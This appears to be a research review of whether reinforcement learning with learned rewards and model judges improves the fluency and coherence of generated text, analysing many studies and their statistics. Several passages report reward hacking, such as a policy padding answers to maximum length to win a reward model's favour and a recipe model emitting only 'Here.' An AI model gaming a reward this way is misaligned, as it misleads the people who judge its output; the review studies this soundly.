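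A model judge can reasonably replace human raters for easily reversed decisions, such as discarding the worst of twenty saved versions of a policy. For a final decision, the team should rely on the judge alone only if they have already compared its verdicts with readers' verdicts on similar pairs, including outputs from an RL-trained policy. The judge should also have as little as possible in common with the reward model. Even then, a few dozen new human votes are a cheap way to check that the judge's verdicts still match readers'.

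An LLM judge that supplements human raters can be useful even if it is much less accurate than one that replaces them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for how many human reviews are still needed at each level of the judge's predictive accuracy, and shows that even a modest correlation with human ratings reduces the number. It treats human ratings as the standard and does not address inconsistent or unreliable raters.

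### When raters favour length or style

A more basic objection to human studies is that raters may reward the wrong things. If people like long or confident text, a reward model trained on their preferences will score it highly. The fine-tuned language model will then produce more of it, and new raters will judge that model to be better.

Liu and colleagues found strong evidence of such preferences. They had crowdworkers score news summaries from 12 systems in two tasks. In the first, workers saw only the summaries and said which they liked. In the second, they also saw the article and judged how well each summary covered its important content. The systems' average scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.93, even though workers in the first task couldn't judge coverage without the article. Scores from the second task also had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length.

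Individual raters showed the same pattern. In a small follow-up with four of them, raters' coverage scores correlated more strongly with their own scores from the task without the article (0.40) than with other people's coverage scores (0.19). The coverage task also had more statistical power than the tasks in which raters compared summaries with a reference, so high power doesn't guarantee that a study measures what it is supposed to.

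The preference for length is partly reasonable, because longer summaries can hold more information. GSum, one of the 12 systems, wrote summaries about 40% longer than those of another, GLOBAL, and included 44% of the reference facts, compared with GLOBAL's 36%. When Liu and colleagues penalized extra length, the two systems scored almost the same, at 34.9 and 34.1. Whether the longer summaries are better depends on how much readers value brevity, and a rater paid to read one summary has little reason to value brevity.

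The team can separate length from other qualities by fitting a logistic model to the untied votes:

$$P(\text{new summary preferred}) = \sigma(a + b\,d),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $d$ is the logarithm of the new summary's length divided by the old one's. When the lengths are equal, $d$ is zero and the estimated preference is $\sigma(a)$. If $a$ is 0.2, for example, readers prefer the new summary 55% of the time at equal length. The team should report both the raw and the adjusted preference, because the adjustment also removes any real benefit of the extra content.

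Liu and colleagues did not test confident style directly, but length can't explain all of their results. In a separate comparison, summaries from GPT-3 and an older model, BART, both averaged 69.5 words. Raters scored GPT-3 higher both when they saw the article (3.76 against 3.52 out of 5) and when they didn't (3.72 against 3.58), although BART's summaries included more of the reference facts (37% against 27%). Raters may have liked GPT-3's fluency, tone or choice of content, but an overall preference doesn't show which.

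A team that suspects style is influencing the ratings can have a second group of raters judge the summaries without the article. If this group prefers the new summaries as strongly as the first group did, the preference may have little to do with accuracy or coverage. That is fine if the raters were asked about fluency, but a warning sign if they were asked about overall quality. The team can then have raters check specific facts, as Liu and colleagues did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.75 for checking facts and 0.22 for general coverage scores. Checking facts takes longer and doesn't measure how well the text reads, so it works best alongside a separate fluency question.

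## Evidence on fluency

A reward module can make a model's text more fluent, or it can preserve fluency while changing something else, such as how helpful the answers are. To test whether fluency improved, raters have to compare the trained policy with the base model. Preserving fluency is a reason to use a reward module only if other ways of making the same change would have reduced fluency. To test that, raters have to compare the policy with a model trained in one of those other ways. The most careful human study of fluency compared an RL-trained model with an SFT model, but not with the model before RL.

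### A judge that writes poor Norwegian

Samuel and colleagues wanted a chat model that writes Norwegian like a native speaker, but they had no Norwegian example answers for training. The usual substitute is to machine-translate an English dataset and use it for SFT, but translated text tends to follow the patterns of the source language, a fault called translationese. For example, one SFT model wrote "på en natt i mai" (on a night in May), although Norwegian omits "på" in this phrase.

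Their own method has three stages. The first, pretraining on Norwegian, teaches the model to write the language. They used NorMistral 11B, which is the multilingual model Mistral Nemo with extra pretraining on Norwegian. The second stage, a single pass of SFT on 1,000 English conversations, teaches the model to answer prompts. In the third, RL, the policy wrote eight answers to each Norwegian prompt, and a judge graded each answer from 1 to 10, using a human-written English answer to the same prompt as a reference. The policy learned only from its own answers, so it never trained on a translated one.

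For the judge, Samuel and colleagues deliberately chose the official chat version of Mistral Nemo, which writes poor Norwegian. It comes from the same original model as the policy, so the policy could not have become fluent by learning from a better writer.

The comparison model was the same model after its English SFT, trained further on machine-translated answers to the same prompts. Five native speakers compared the fluency of answers from the RL policy, this translated-SFT model and the judge. Each spent 15 to 20 hours rating 300 pairs, three pairings for each of 100 prompts. They had to ignore accuracy, completeness and length, and could call two answers equally fluent. The win rates count such ties as half a win.

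| | Against translated SFT | Against the judge |
|---|---|---|
| RL policy | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Translated SFT | – | 87.5% |

For every 100 prompts, the raters found the RL answer more fluent on roughly 51, the SFT answer more fluent on 16, and the two equally fluent on 33. Excluding ties, they preferred RL about 76% of the time, with a 95% interval from 65% to 85%. A preference this strong is unlikely to be due to chance, although the study trained only one model of each kind. Both models wrote very fluent Norwegian, and the difference came mostly from occasional translationese in the SFT answers.

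The RL policy's lead over the judge is larger, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of RL because the SFT model beat the judge almost as often. Most of that lead probably comes from the extra Norwegian pretraining.

### The same test with eight judges

Samuel and colleagues then repeated the RL stage with eight different judges. Human ratings of every policy would have cost too much, so they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model to score fluency automatically. They trained it to score corrected sentences from language learners' essays above the originals, and native Norwegian sentences above versions machine-translated into English and back. When the human raters preferred one answer, the reward model also scored that answer higher 85.5% of the time.

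| Judge | Judge's fluency | Judge's win rate on writing tasks | Fluency of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 29.7 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 70.4 | 94.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.9 | 20.2 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 50.0 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 57.7 | 93.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 43.5 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43.2 | 59.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 75.2 | 92.9 |

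The judges' fluency varied by 45 points and the policies' fluency by only 2.1, with a correlation of 0.067 between the two. With eight judges, this correlation is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.74), so the narrow range of the policies' scores is the better evidence.

Samuel and colleagues saw no clear link between policy fluency and the judges' other abilities, but their data may contain one. The judges' win rates on Norwegian rewriting and summarising tasks have a correlation of 0.77 with policy fluency. This may be chance, since it is the highest of three correlations one could calculate. Even if the link is real, going from the weakest judge on these tasks to the strongest would raise policy fluency by less than 2 points.

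The covariance formula implies that average fluency stays about the same if nearly all of the policy's own answers are fluent and the judge's grades are only weakly related to fluency. SFT, by contrast, can teach the model to write sentences that it would almost never have written before.

If this explanation is right, fluency depends more on the source of the answers than on RL. SFT on the policy's own highest-graded answers should then also preserve fluency, with less compute, but the study did not test this. Translation quality also matters. The SFT model scored 85.7 for fluency with translations from Tower-Plus, the largest translation model tested, and 68.2 with those from the smallest. A better translator might reduce RL's lead further.

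RL also did not fully repair the damage done by earlier training. After RL, the policy scored 91.0 when the short SFT stage had used translated conversations, compared with 94.2 when it had used English ones.

### Whether RL made the Norwegian better

In a longer run, the fluency score rose from 87.5 before RL to about 93 after 50 training steps, at least partly because the model stopped answering Norwegian prompts in English. Before RL, it had just trained on English conversations and sometimes answered in English, which lowered its score. By step 50 it always answered in Norwegian. The score then stayed level, although the answers were still becoming more useful at step 75.

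The judge's instructions had five criteria, and fluency was not one of them. The closest was whether the text was easy to read. But the instructions capped the grade at 2 out of 10 for answering a Norwegian prompt in English, so the reward did target the fault that disappeared. A few lines of language-detection code could have done the same job, so this gain is weak evidence for a learned judge.

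The human ratings cannot show whether RL improved the Norwegian, because the raters never saw answers from the model before RL. A fair test would include that model and use only prompts that both models answered in Norwegian. Under the guidelines, raters had to treat an answer even partly in English as less fluent, so the earlier model would otherwise have lost some comparisons just for using English. The study is good evidence that RL preserved fluency better than SFT on translated answers did, but not that RL increased it.

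### Checking fluency before giving a reward

The Norwegian judge read whole answers, so a badly broken one would probably have received a low grade. A reward that depends on only part of the answer can ruin fluency. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train models that check mathematical proofs. The model writes a long analysis and ends with a verdict, and the reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct. A guess is correct about half the time, so a rambling or broken analysis could easily earn the full reward, and training then made such text more common. In the failed runs that Yang and colleagues inspected, repeated phrases and loops appeared first, and the output often degenerated within the next 5 to 10 training steps.

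A second language model checked the analyses for repetition, loops, stray comments and unsupported verdicts, but did not check the mathematics. An analysis earned no reward if the model found any of these faults, even when the verdict was correct. With this check and a change to how training weights long and short outputs, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps.

The check flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of outputs in one stretch of training. Yang and colleagues put its true positive and true negative rates at about 96% each, but that true negative rate is inconsistent with so few flags, because a check that wrongly flagged 4% of normal outputs would flag at least about 4% of all outputs. They may have meant that human inspection confirmed 96% of the flags and 96% of the passes. In that case, about 4% of the outputs that passed were faulty, and the check missed more faults than it caught. It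 might still have prevented a collapse by removing the worst cases.

A check like this sets a minimum standard, but it cannot make acceptable text read better because it treats all passing outputs the same. It would suit a summariser whose reward favours sentence fragments, like the one Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE alone.

### Guiding the model word by word

Before RL on language models became common, researchers often used a learned scorer to steer the choice of each token, a method called decoding-time guidance. The language model proposes likely next tokens, and a classifier raises the probability of those that make the text, for example, more positive or less toxic. Because the classifier scores only that property, it can push the model to an unlikely token, and the model then has to continue from there.

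Zhang and Song (2022), in *DisCup*, compared several such methods on GPT2-large, a small model by current standards. They measured fluency by perplexity, which comes from the average log-probability that a language model gives to the $T$ tokens of a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 49 means each token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 49 equally likely tokens. The table covers positive continuations of neutral prompts, but its human scores cover the whole sentiment experiment.

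| Method | Where the control happens | Positive continuations | Perplexity | Human fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE-style classifier | Decoding | 96.9% | 229 | – |
| GeDi | Decoding | 86.0% | 124 | – |
| PPLM | Decoding | 52.7% | 114 | – |
| DExperts | Decoding | 94.5% | 61 | 6.5 |
| DisCup | Training | 95.0% | 49 | 6.9 |
| CTRL | Training | 77.2% | 48 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary prompt-tuning | Training | 78.1% | 38 | 6.4 |

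The most useful comparison is between the FUDGE-style method and DisCup, because both use the same classifier to rank about the same number of candidate tokens. The FUDGE-style method applies the classifier at each word as the model generates text. DisCup uses it beforehand to train a short prefix that steers the otherwise unchanged model. The two methods produced positive text almost equally often, but perplexity was nearly five times as high with the FUDGE-style method.

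Perplexity exaggerates the loss of fluency for at least one method. DExperts had clearly higher perplexity than CTRL and ordinary prompt-tuning, yet people rated its fluency about the same. GPT2-large both wrote the text and supplied the perplexity scores, which favours methods that stay close to its usual output. Zhang and Song did not report human ratings for the three methods with the highest perplexity, so we don't know how much fluency those methods really lost. The loss also depends on the task. When the aim was to avoid toxic text, PPLM's perplexity was 48, about the same as a model with extra training on suitable text (47), while the FUDGE-style method reached 355.

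The results do not include unguided GPT2-large, so they rank the methods but do not show how much fluency each one lost. Still, a team with a good classifier has little reason to apply it to every word when the team can use it for RL or to choose between finished outputs.

### Rewarding fluency directly

If a reward that ignores fluency leaves it about where it was, the next step is to reward fluency directly. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *MENLO*. They collected human ratings of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties and trained a judge to predict those ratings. They used the judge as the reward for Qwen3-4B, a small model that could already hold a conversation. The training prompts covered fluency, tone, and how well the tone suited the local culture.

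Native speakers of ten languages compared answers from before and after RL, a comparison missing from the Norwegian study. They preferred the trained model in 55.7% of cases and the original in 35.2%, with 9.1% ties. The average score rose from 3.31 to 3.67 on a 5-point scale, about a fifth of the way to the maximum. The trained model won 61% of untied pairs. The number of prompts that people rated is not stated, but an even share of the test set would be about 300, which would give a 95% interval from about 55% to 67%.

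This is the best available evidence that a learned reward can improve how a model writes, but the human result combines fluency with the two kinds of tone. The only separate figure for fluency, a gain of 0.89 points, comes from language models acting as judges, which overstated the gains. In the ten languages that people also rated, the judge closest to the human raters put the overall gain at 0.86 points, while people put it at 0.36. If the judges overstated the fluency gain by the same proportion, the real gain was a little under 0.4 points.

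Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the judges reward a caricature of native style. A policy trained on such a judge might overuse local expressions, and other LLM judges would probably still score it highly. Their definition of fluency also includes coherence and clarity, so even a separate human score would cover more than grammar and natural phrasing. The study has no SFT arm, so it does not show whether training on the highest-rated answers would have worked equally well.

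### Weak base models and low-resource languages

Fluency should have the most room to improve in languages that the base model writes badly. The strongest human preference for RL in such a language is Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' result for Traditional Chinese, but their rater judged overall quality, not fluency. If the gain came largely from using the right script, it resembles the early gain in Norwegian, when the model stopped answering in English. A simple program could detect either fault, so a team should try using one before training a reward model to fix the problem.

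Reward models also tend to be weaker in languages with little training data. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested their two reward models on six versions of each sentence, ranging from a human translation to nonsense. In Tibetan, COMET-Kiwi's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true quality ranking, compared with at least 0.81 in the other 12 languages. Half of the reward for Tibetan was therefore close to noise. The other reward model, LaBSE, reached 0.89, but it measures whether a translation keeps the source's meaning, not how well it reads.

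A short RL run raised the Tibetan chrF++ score from 23.4 to 26.4, but in a longer run the score collapsed to below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues explain that the sampled translations of each sentence came to receive almost equal rewards. GRPO turned the tiny differences into large updates, and the model began to produce degenerate text. Saving the best version during training avoided the damage. A team working on a language like Tibetan should have a native speaker read samples throughout training.

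*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that does not need a quality model for each language. The policy translates an English sentence into the target language and back, and the reward depends on how closely the result matches the original. The paper reports higher chrF++ scores and says the method works particularly well for languages with very little data, such as Dyula, Central Aymara and Wolof. It also reports gains in fluency, measured by the average log-probability of the translations under a separate language model.

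Perplexity is calculated from log-probability, so it has the same weakness: human ratings hardly followed log-probability in the decoding experiments. Log-probability can also rise because a model has started to repeat itself or use more common words. In a language with little training text, the scoring model may be a poor guide to natural writing, so ratings from native speakers are more necessary there than in English.

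## Evidence on coherence

A learned verifier has a better chance of improving coherence than fluency, because coherence belongs to the whole text, while likelihood training works word by word. In SFT, the loss for an example answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum with one term per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a hotel review complains about the breakfast, and a model continuing the review calls it "delicious" where the human reviewer wrote "cold". In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that contradiction affects one of several hundred terms in the loss. The model also predicts each word from human-written text during SFT, so it gets no practice at continuing its own sentences. Training with a reward for the finished review can make the whole text less likely because of the contradiction.

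The probability of a text is the product of its next-word probabilities, so a perfect next-word predictor would write as coherently as people do. Today's large models predict well enough that most of the remaining room for improvement in coherence is probably in long texts. A summary of four sentences has six pairs of sentences, while a story of 100 sentences has 4,950. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a contradiction, about 0.06% of the summaries and 39% of the stories would contain at least one. A coherence reward would therefore probably help the summarisation team less than it would help a team whose model writes long reports.

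### Training a verifier on shuffled reviews

Developers can train a coherence verifier without human ratings by damaging human-written texts and teaching it to score the originals higher. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did this with TripAdvisor and Yelp reviews in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*. Their language model was a recurrent network, tiny by current standards, and it generated the next five sentences of a review from the first five.

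They trained two verifiers, which they call discriminators. The coherence discriminator turns the opening $S$ and the continuation $T$ into vectors and measures how closely the two point in the same direction, which gives a score $D(S,T)$ between −1 and 1. It represents each sentence by the average of its word vectors, so it ignores the order of words within a sentence. For each real continuation in a batch of $B$ reviews, the discriminator also scores $2B-1$ false ones:

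- $B-1$ continuations taken from other reviews
- the real continuation with its sentences in a different order
- $B-1$ continuations from other reviews, also with their sentences reordered.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 0.2 - D(S,T) + \bar{D}_{\text{false}}\big),$$

where $\bar{D}_{\text{false}}$ is an average over the false continuations, each weighted by $e^{2D}$ so that the most convincing ones count more. The loss reaches zero once the real continuation scores 0.2 above that average.

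The cohesion discriminator does the same for neighbouring sentences but takes word order into account. Its negative examples are sentences from elsewhere and real next sentences with their words scrambled.

One example from the paper shows the difference between coherence and cohesion. The opening is a complaint about an overpriced hotel with one small, dirty shower per floor. The real continuation, about uncomfortable beds and incompetent staff, has a coherence score of 0.37. A false continuation, with praise for the restaurants and the clean rooms, scores −0.20. The average cohesion scores within the two continuations are almost the same, 0.04 and 0.03, because each sentence follows the previous one about equally well in both.

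The coherence discriminator may have learned more about topic and mood than about organisation. In a batch of 32, each review has 63 false continuations, and only one of them tests sentence order alone. Even if that one scored 0.5 and all the others scored zero, it would carry only about 4% of the weight in the average.

For RL, the reward is the discriminator's score for the generated text minus its average score for false continuations. Cho and colleagues weighted the coherence and cohesion rewards equally and continued supervised training alongside RL to keep the text grammatical.

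On hotel reviews, BLEU-4 (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.19 to 0.24 with both rewards, to 0.25 with the coherence reward alone, and to 0.27 with the cohesion reward alone. The extra supervised training may account for part of these gains, since the trained models also became better at predicting the human continuations, which is the aim of supervised training. The study did not test further supervised training alone.

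### Whether readers found the reviews more coherent

Cho and colleagues then took 200 hotel reviews and had up to seven crowdworkers compare the continuations from before and after RL. They removed some judges as probable spammers. The paper's percentages for the remaining judges add up to slightly more than 100.

| | Preferred RL | Neutral | Preferred the model before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, remaining judges | 37.2% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
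| Coherence, all judges | 39.3% | 23.1% | 37.6% |
| Cohesion, remaining judges | 36.4% | 33.6% | 30.5% |
| Cohesion, all judges | 36.3% | 26.6% | 37.1% |

Among the remaining judges, RL leads on coherence by 5.4 points. If judges of the same review always agreed, the study would amount to 200 independent votes. The standard error would then be 5.9 points, and the lead would be 0.9 standard errors. If every judgment were independent, the lead would be 1.9 standard errors, because the percentages are consistent with only about 850 judgments after the removals. It would be 2.4 if all seven judges had rated every review, giving 1,400 judgments. The true figure is between 0.9 and 1.9, so the result is not significant at the 5% level even if every judgment was independent.

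Removing judges had an even larger effect. Cho and colleagues removed anyone who preferred the RL text to the human-written text more than 40% of the time. With all judges included, the RL model leads by only 1.6 points on coherence, and the pre-RL model is slightly ahead on cohesion.

This rule removed judges who preferred the RL text to the human text more than 40% of the time. The judges as a group did so about 35% of the time, so the cut-off was close to a normal result. A careful judge with a true rate of 35% would have about a one-in-eight chance of exceeding 40% over 100 comparisons. Because the rule removes people who liked the RL text, it doesn't obviously favour RL, but it does make the human writing look better. Checks with deliberately damaged text would have caught careless judges without using the outcome of the study.

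### Rewarding the order of steps in recipes

Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, focused on sentence order. Their model, also a small recurrent network, wrote a recipe from a title and a list of ingredients. To build the reward, they trained a second network $f$ that reads the sentences of a recipe in sequence and outputs a vector. Training made the vector for a real recipe as different as possible from the vector for the same recipe read backwards. The reward for a generated recipe is then

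$$r = \cos\big(f(\text{generated}), f(\text{real})\big) - \cos\big(f(\text{generated}), f(\text{real, reversed})\big),$$

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This reward needs a human-written recipe for every prompt, as BLEU does.

The reward lowered BLEU-1, which counts single matching words, from 26.9 to 23.7 when it was applied to whole recipes. A version that scored runs of three to six sentences and gave each sentence its own reward raised BLEU-1 to 27.8. Both versions needed some likelihood training alongside RL. Without it, the model exploited the reward, for example by generating only the word "Here." as a recipe for chili grits.

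For each of 100 test recipes, three crowdworkers compared the output of a model trained on the order reward and BLEU-4 together with the output of another model. Each cell below gives the percentage who preferred the model trained on both, followed by the percentage who preferred the other model.

| | Against likelihood training | Against a BLEU-1 reward | Against a BLEU-1 reward, long recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
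| Fluency | 44.7 to 33.0 | 37.3 to 38.7 | 38.3 to 39.1 |
| Ingredient use | 44.0 to 35.0 | 36.3 to 32.7 | 39.2 to 26.7 |
| Completing the dish | 43.0 to 34.7 | 37.7 to 35.3 | 41.8 to 32.5 |
| Order of actions | 45.3 to 37.7 | 40.3 to 41.0 | 44.2 to 43.3 |

The learned reward beat likelihood training on every question. Its lead was largest on fluency and smallest on the order of actions, even though it was designed to improve order. It narrowly lost to the BLEU-1 reward on fluency and order, by four and two votes out of 300.

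Bosselut and colleagues conclude from the last column that the reward improves global coherence in long text. The percentages in that column fit 120 judgments, so the result for the order of actions is 53 votes to 52. The leads are larger on ingredient use (47 to 32) and completing the dish (50 to 39). Doing either well requires keeping track of the whole recipe, so both count as coherence in a broad sense. Even the lead on ingredients is only about 1.7 standard errors if every vote is independent.

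An automatic measure provides somewhat better evidence on order. Bosselut and colleagues extracted the sequence of cooking actions from each recipe and calculated BLEU-4 on those instead of the words. The score was 4.83 after likelihood training, 4.99 with BLEU-4 as the reward and 5.60 with the order reward alone. But this measure and the order reward both favor similarity to the same reference recipe, so they are not independent.

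### A reward model for stories

The best recent result from human evaluation comes from fiction. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that was further pretrained on stories, then given supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. The model continues a story from character profiles, earlier events and an outline.

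The reward model wrote an analysis of two continuations, covering coherence, originality, emotional engagement and fidelity to the outline, and then picked the better one. During RL, it compared each story in a group with one randomly chosen story from that group. A story earned +1 if it won and −1 if it lost. The reward model agreed with professional screenwriters' judgments on 68.3% of 500 pairs, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size.

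Human annotators compared stories for 300 new prompts.

| RL model against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model after SFT | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| RL with the Bradley–Terry reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The RL model won 81% of untied comparisons with its SFT version. If each prompt had one vote, the 95% interval is about 75% to 85%, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

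The Bradley–Terry reward model's 54.1% agreement on 500 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing, so the run that used it works almost like a random-reward control. This makes the study more informative than most. The full system also used a refined training procedure, so Li and colleagues trained another model with that procedure and the weak reward. The full system had a 62.7% win rate against it. At least part of the improvement therefore came from the judgements of the full system's reward model, rather than from RL or the refinements alone.

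These win rates are for whole stories, so they do not show how much coherence contributed to the preference. Annotators may have preferred livelier dialogue or stories that followed the outline more closely. The win rates are also not adjusted for length.

### Longer answers and more formatting

It is easy to mistake length and layout for better writing. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*) trained a small reward model, PrefBERT, on 19,000 answers with quality ratings and reference answers. They then used it as the reward in GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, on questions and writing tasks that call for a paragraph or more. For comparison, they also trained the model with SFT, and with GRPO using other rewards, which were ROUGE-L, BERTScore (a metric that compares word meanings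 with those in a reference) and GRM-Llama-3B, a general reward model about 20 times the size of PrefBERT.

GPT-4 scored the full test set from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors scored answers to a sample of 150 prompts on the same scale, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Training | GPT-4's score | People's score | Words per answer | Answers with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
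| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 29% |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 16% |
| RL, ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 22% |
| RL, BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24% |
| RL, PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81% |
| RL, GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 67% |

The last row is a clear case of reward hacking. The general reward model gave higher scores to longer answers, and by training step 60 the policy's answers were reaching the maximum length. GPT-4 gave the resulting model the highest score in the table, but people scored it much lower than the model it started from. Using GPT-4 as the only judge would have hidden that this was one of the study's worst models.

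People rated the model trained with PrefBERT above both the starting model and the model trained on ROUGE-L, but the size of its lead is unclear because the reported scores are inconsistent. Its overall score is 0.15 points above the starting model's and 0.05 above the ROUGE-L model's. However, the 3.36 overall score can't be the average of its three dataset scores, which are all higher (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). The dataset scores suggest leads of about 0.28 points over the starting model and 0.35 over the ROUGE-L model.

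Li and colleagues examined 26 cases in which annotators preferred PrefBERT's answer to the starting model's. They describe the preferred answers as more fluent and cohesive, and more likely to obey limits such as "explain in 2 sentences". The annotators often noted that formatted answers were easier to read. PrefBERT used markdown in 81% of its answers, so the formatting may have influenced the scores and helped annotators guess which model wrote each answer.

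### Scores for how well events connect

Two recent studies measured something closer to coherence, but relied mainly or entirely on model judges. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) trained three models to rewrite the ending of a five-sentence story after one event was changed. In one story, a girl's class lands in Paris and goes sightseeing. In the changed version, the plane crashes and everyone on board dies. A model fine-tuned on human-written endings wrote an ending in which the class still looked forward to the museums.

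The reward came from Selene, a small judge model that identified the stages of a classic plot in each story, such as a disruption, an attempt to repair it and a new state of calm. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger judge, scored the final results. Among other criteria, it rated from 1 to 3 whether the whole story makes sense without breaks in cause or context. Human-written endings averaged 2.93 on this scale.

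| Model | Connection: start | Connection: SFT | Connection: RL | BLEU-4: start | BLEU-4: SFT | BLEU-4: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.39 | 2.50 | 2.86 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.13 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.003 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.81 | 2.44 | 2.89 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.002 |

RL improved the connection score of all three models, although Olmo had little room to improve and gained only 0.08. BLEU fell. The SFT models scored well on BLEU because they kept most of the old ending, as the human editors often had. Unlike the editors, they also kept sentences that the changed event had made impossible. The RL models wrote new endings. The length penalty applied only to retellings more than three times as long as the original, so longer stories may also have lowered BLEU.

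Gemini's connection scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the median of three human annotators, not far below the 0.46 that a single annotator achieved against the other two. In the only human test of the trained models, one author compared the RL and SFT endings of 50 stories blind and preferred RL for 72% of them (95% interval 58% to 83%). But copied endings like the one about the museums are easy to reject. The test is evidence that RL beat SFT on this task, but it did not include the model from before RL, so it can't show whether RL improved that model.

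In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to prefer answers to a detailed writing prompt over answers to the same prompt with some of its requirements deleted. They then used it to train five models with GRPO. The paper reports separate coherence scores for long-form writing, all from model judges. Coherence rose by 1.1 to 5.0 points out of 100 in four of the models and fell by 1.7 points in the fifth, which had started highest, at 94.4.

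Coherence rose by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 4.8 for breadth and depth, which makes sense because the reward model had learned to give higher scores to answers that covered more of the requirements. An overall writing score would have hidden how little coherence changed.

### When the reward rises and readers see no change

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) has no coherence ratings, but it compares three learned rewards with human ratings of the same qualities. The trained model, which started as the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, writes feedback on stories rather than the stories themselves. The rewards scored whether the feedback addressed the story's biggest problem (priority), applied to that particular story (specificity) and would improve the story if followed (actionability). Five native English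 speakers with writing or editing experience each rated 600 pieces of feedback, including some by Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Overall constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before RL | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| RL with all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| RL with the actionability reward only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

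With all three rewards, the learned priority score rose from 0.67 to 0.87 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but people's priority ratings rose by only 0.01. Those ratings rose by 0.22 when Stahl and colleagues left out the priority reward and used only the actionability reward. A learned coherence score could rise in the same way while people's ratings barely change, so a team that combines several rewards should also test each one alone.

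### How reliable reward models are on long text

A coherence reward can only help if the reward model can detect incoherence in texts as long as those the policy generates. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. In most of the test, a model must rank one good response above three worse ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model scored 74.9% overall, and the best score on writing tasks was 83.1%.

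The leading models did about as well on RewardBench 2, which has a similar format and shorter responses, so length alone may not lower accuracy much. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than people, labelled everything except the reasoning tasks, so a high score on the writing tasks means agreement with those two models. The preferred responses to writing prompts were also a third longer on average, which helps any reward model that favours length.

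A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew which responses were worse. They took responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted false or harmful statements into one copy and harmless counterparts into another. GPT-4o became less accurate as the responses grew longer, and it was least accurate when the errors were in the middle. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that outputs a single score, was less affected by length but was most accurate when the errors were near the end.

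A reader can often recognise a false statement from one sentence, but recognising a contradiction means comparing two sentences that may be pages apart. Reward models are therefore probably no better at detecting contradictions than false statements. If a reward model overlooks the middle of a text, training a policy on it would do little to keep the middle coherent.

The format of the judgement also affects its accuracy. On the writing tasks, GPT-4.1 picked the best of four responses 78.1% of the time when it saw them together, but 62.5% of the time when it scored each one separately. Huang and colleagues explain that models often give different responses the same score, which the benchmark counts as an error. Ties also weaken GRPO, so for long texts it may be better to have the judge compare outputs directly, as the reward model for stories did.

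### Separating coherence from style

A judge may also underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. This concern motivated RL-XAR, a training method from Meta that *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes as RL with rubrics (lists of grading criteria) aligned with human experts. If a judge has this bias, RL against it will reward smooth phrasing whether or not the text is well organised, and a similar judge will score the result as an improvement. The bias did not appear in the story-retelling study, where Gemini 3 Flash gave the human endings a higher overall score than those of any model.

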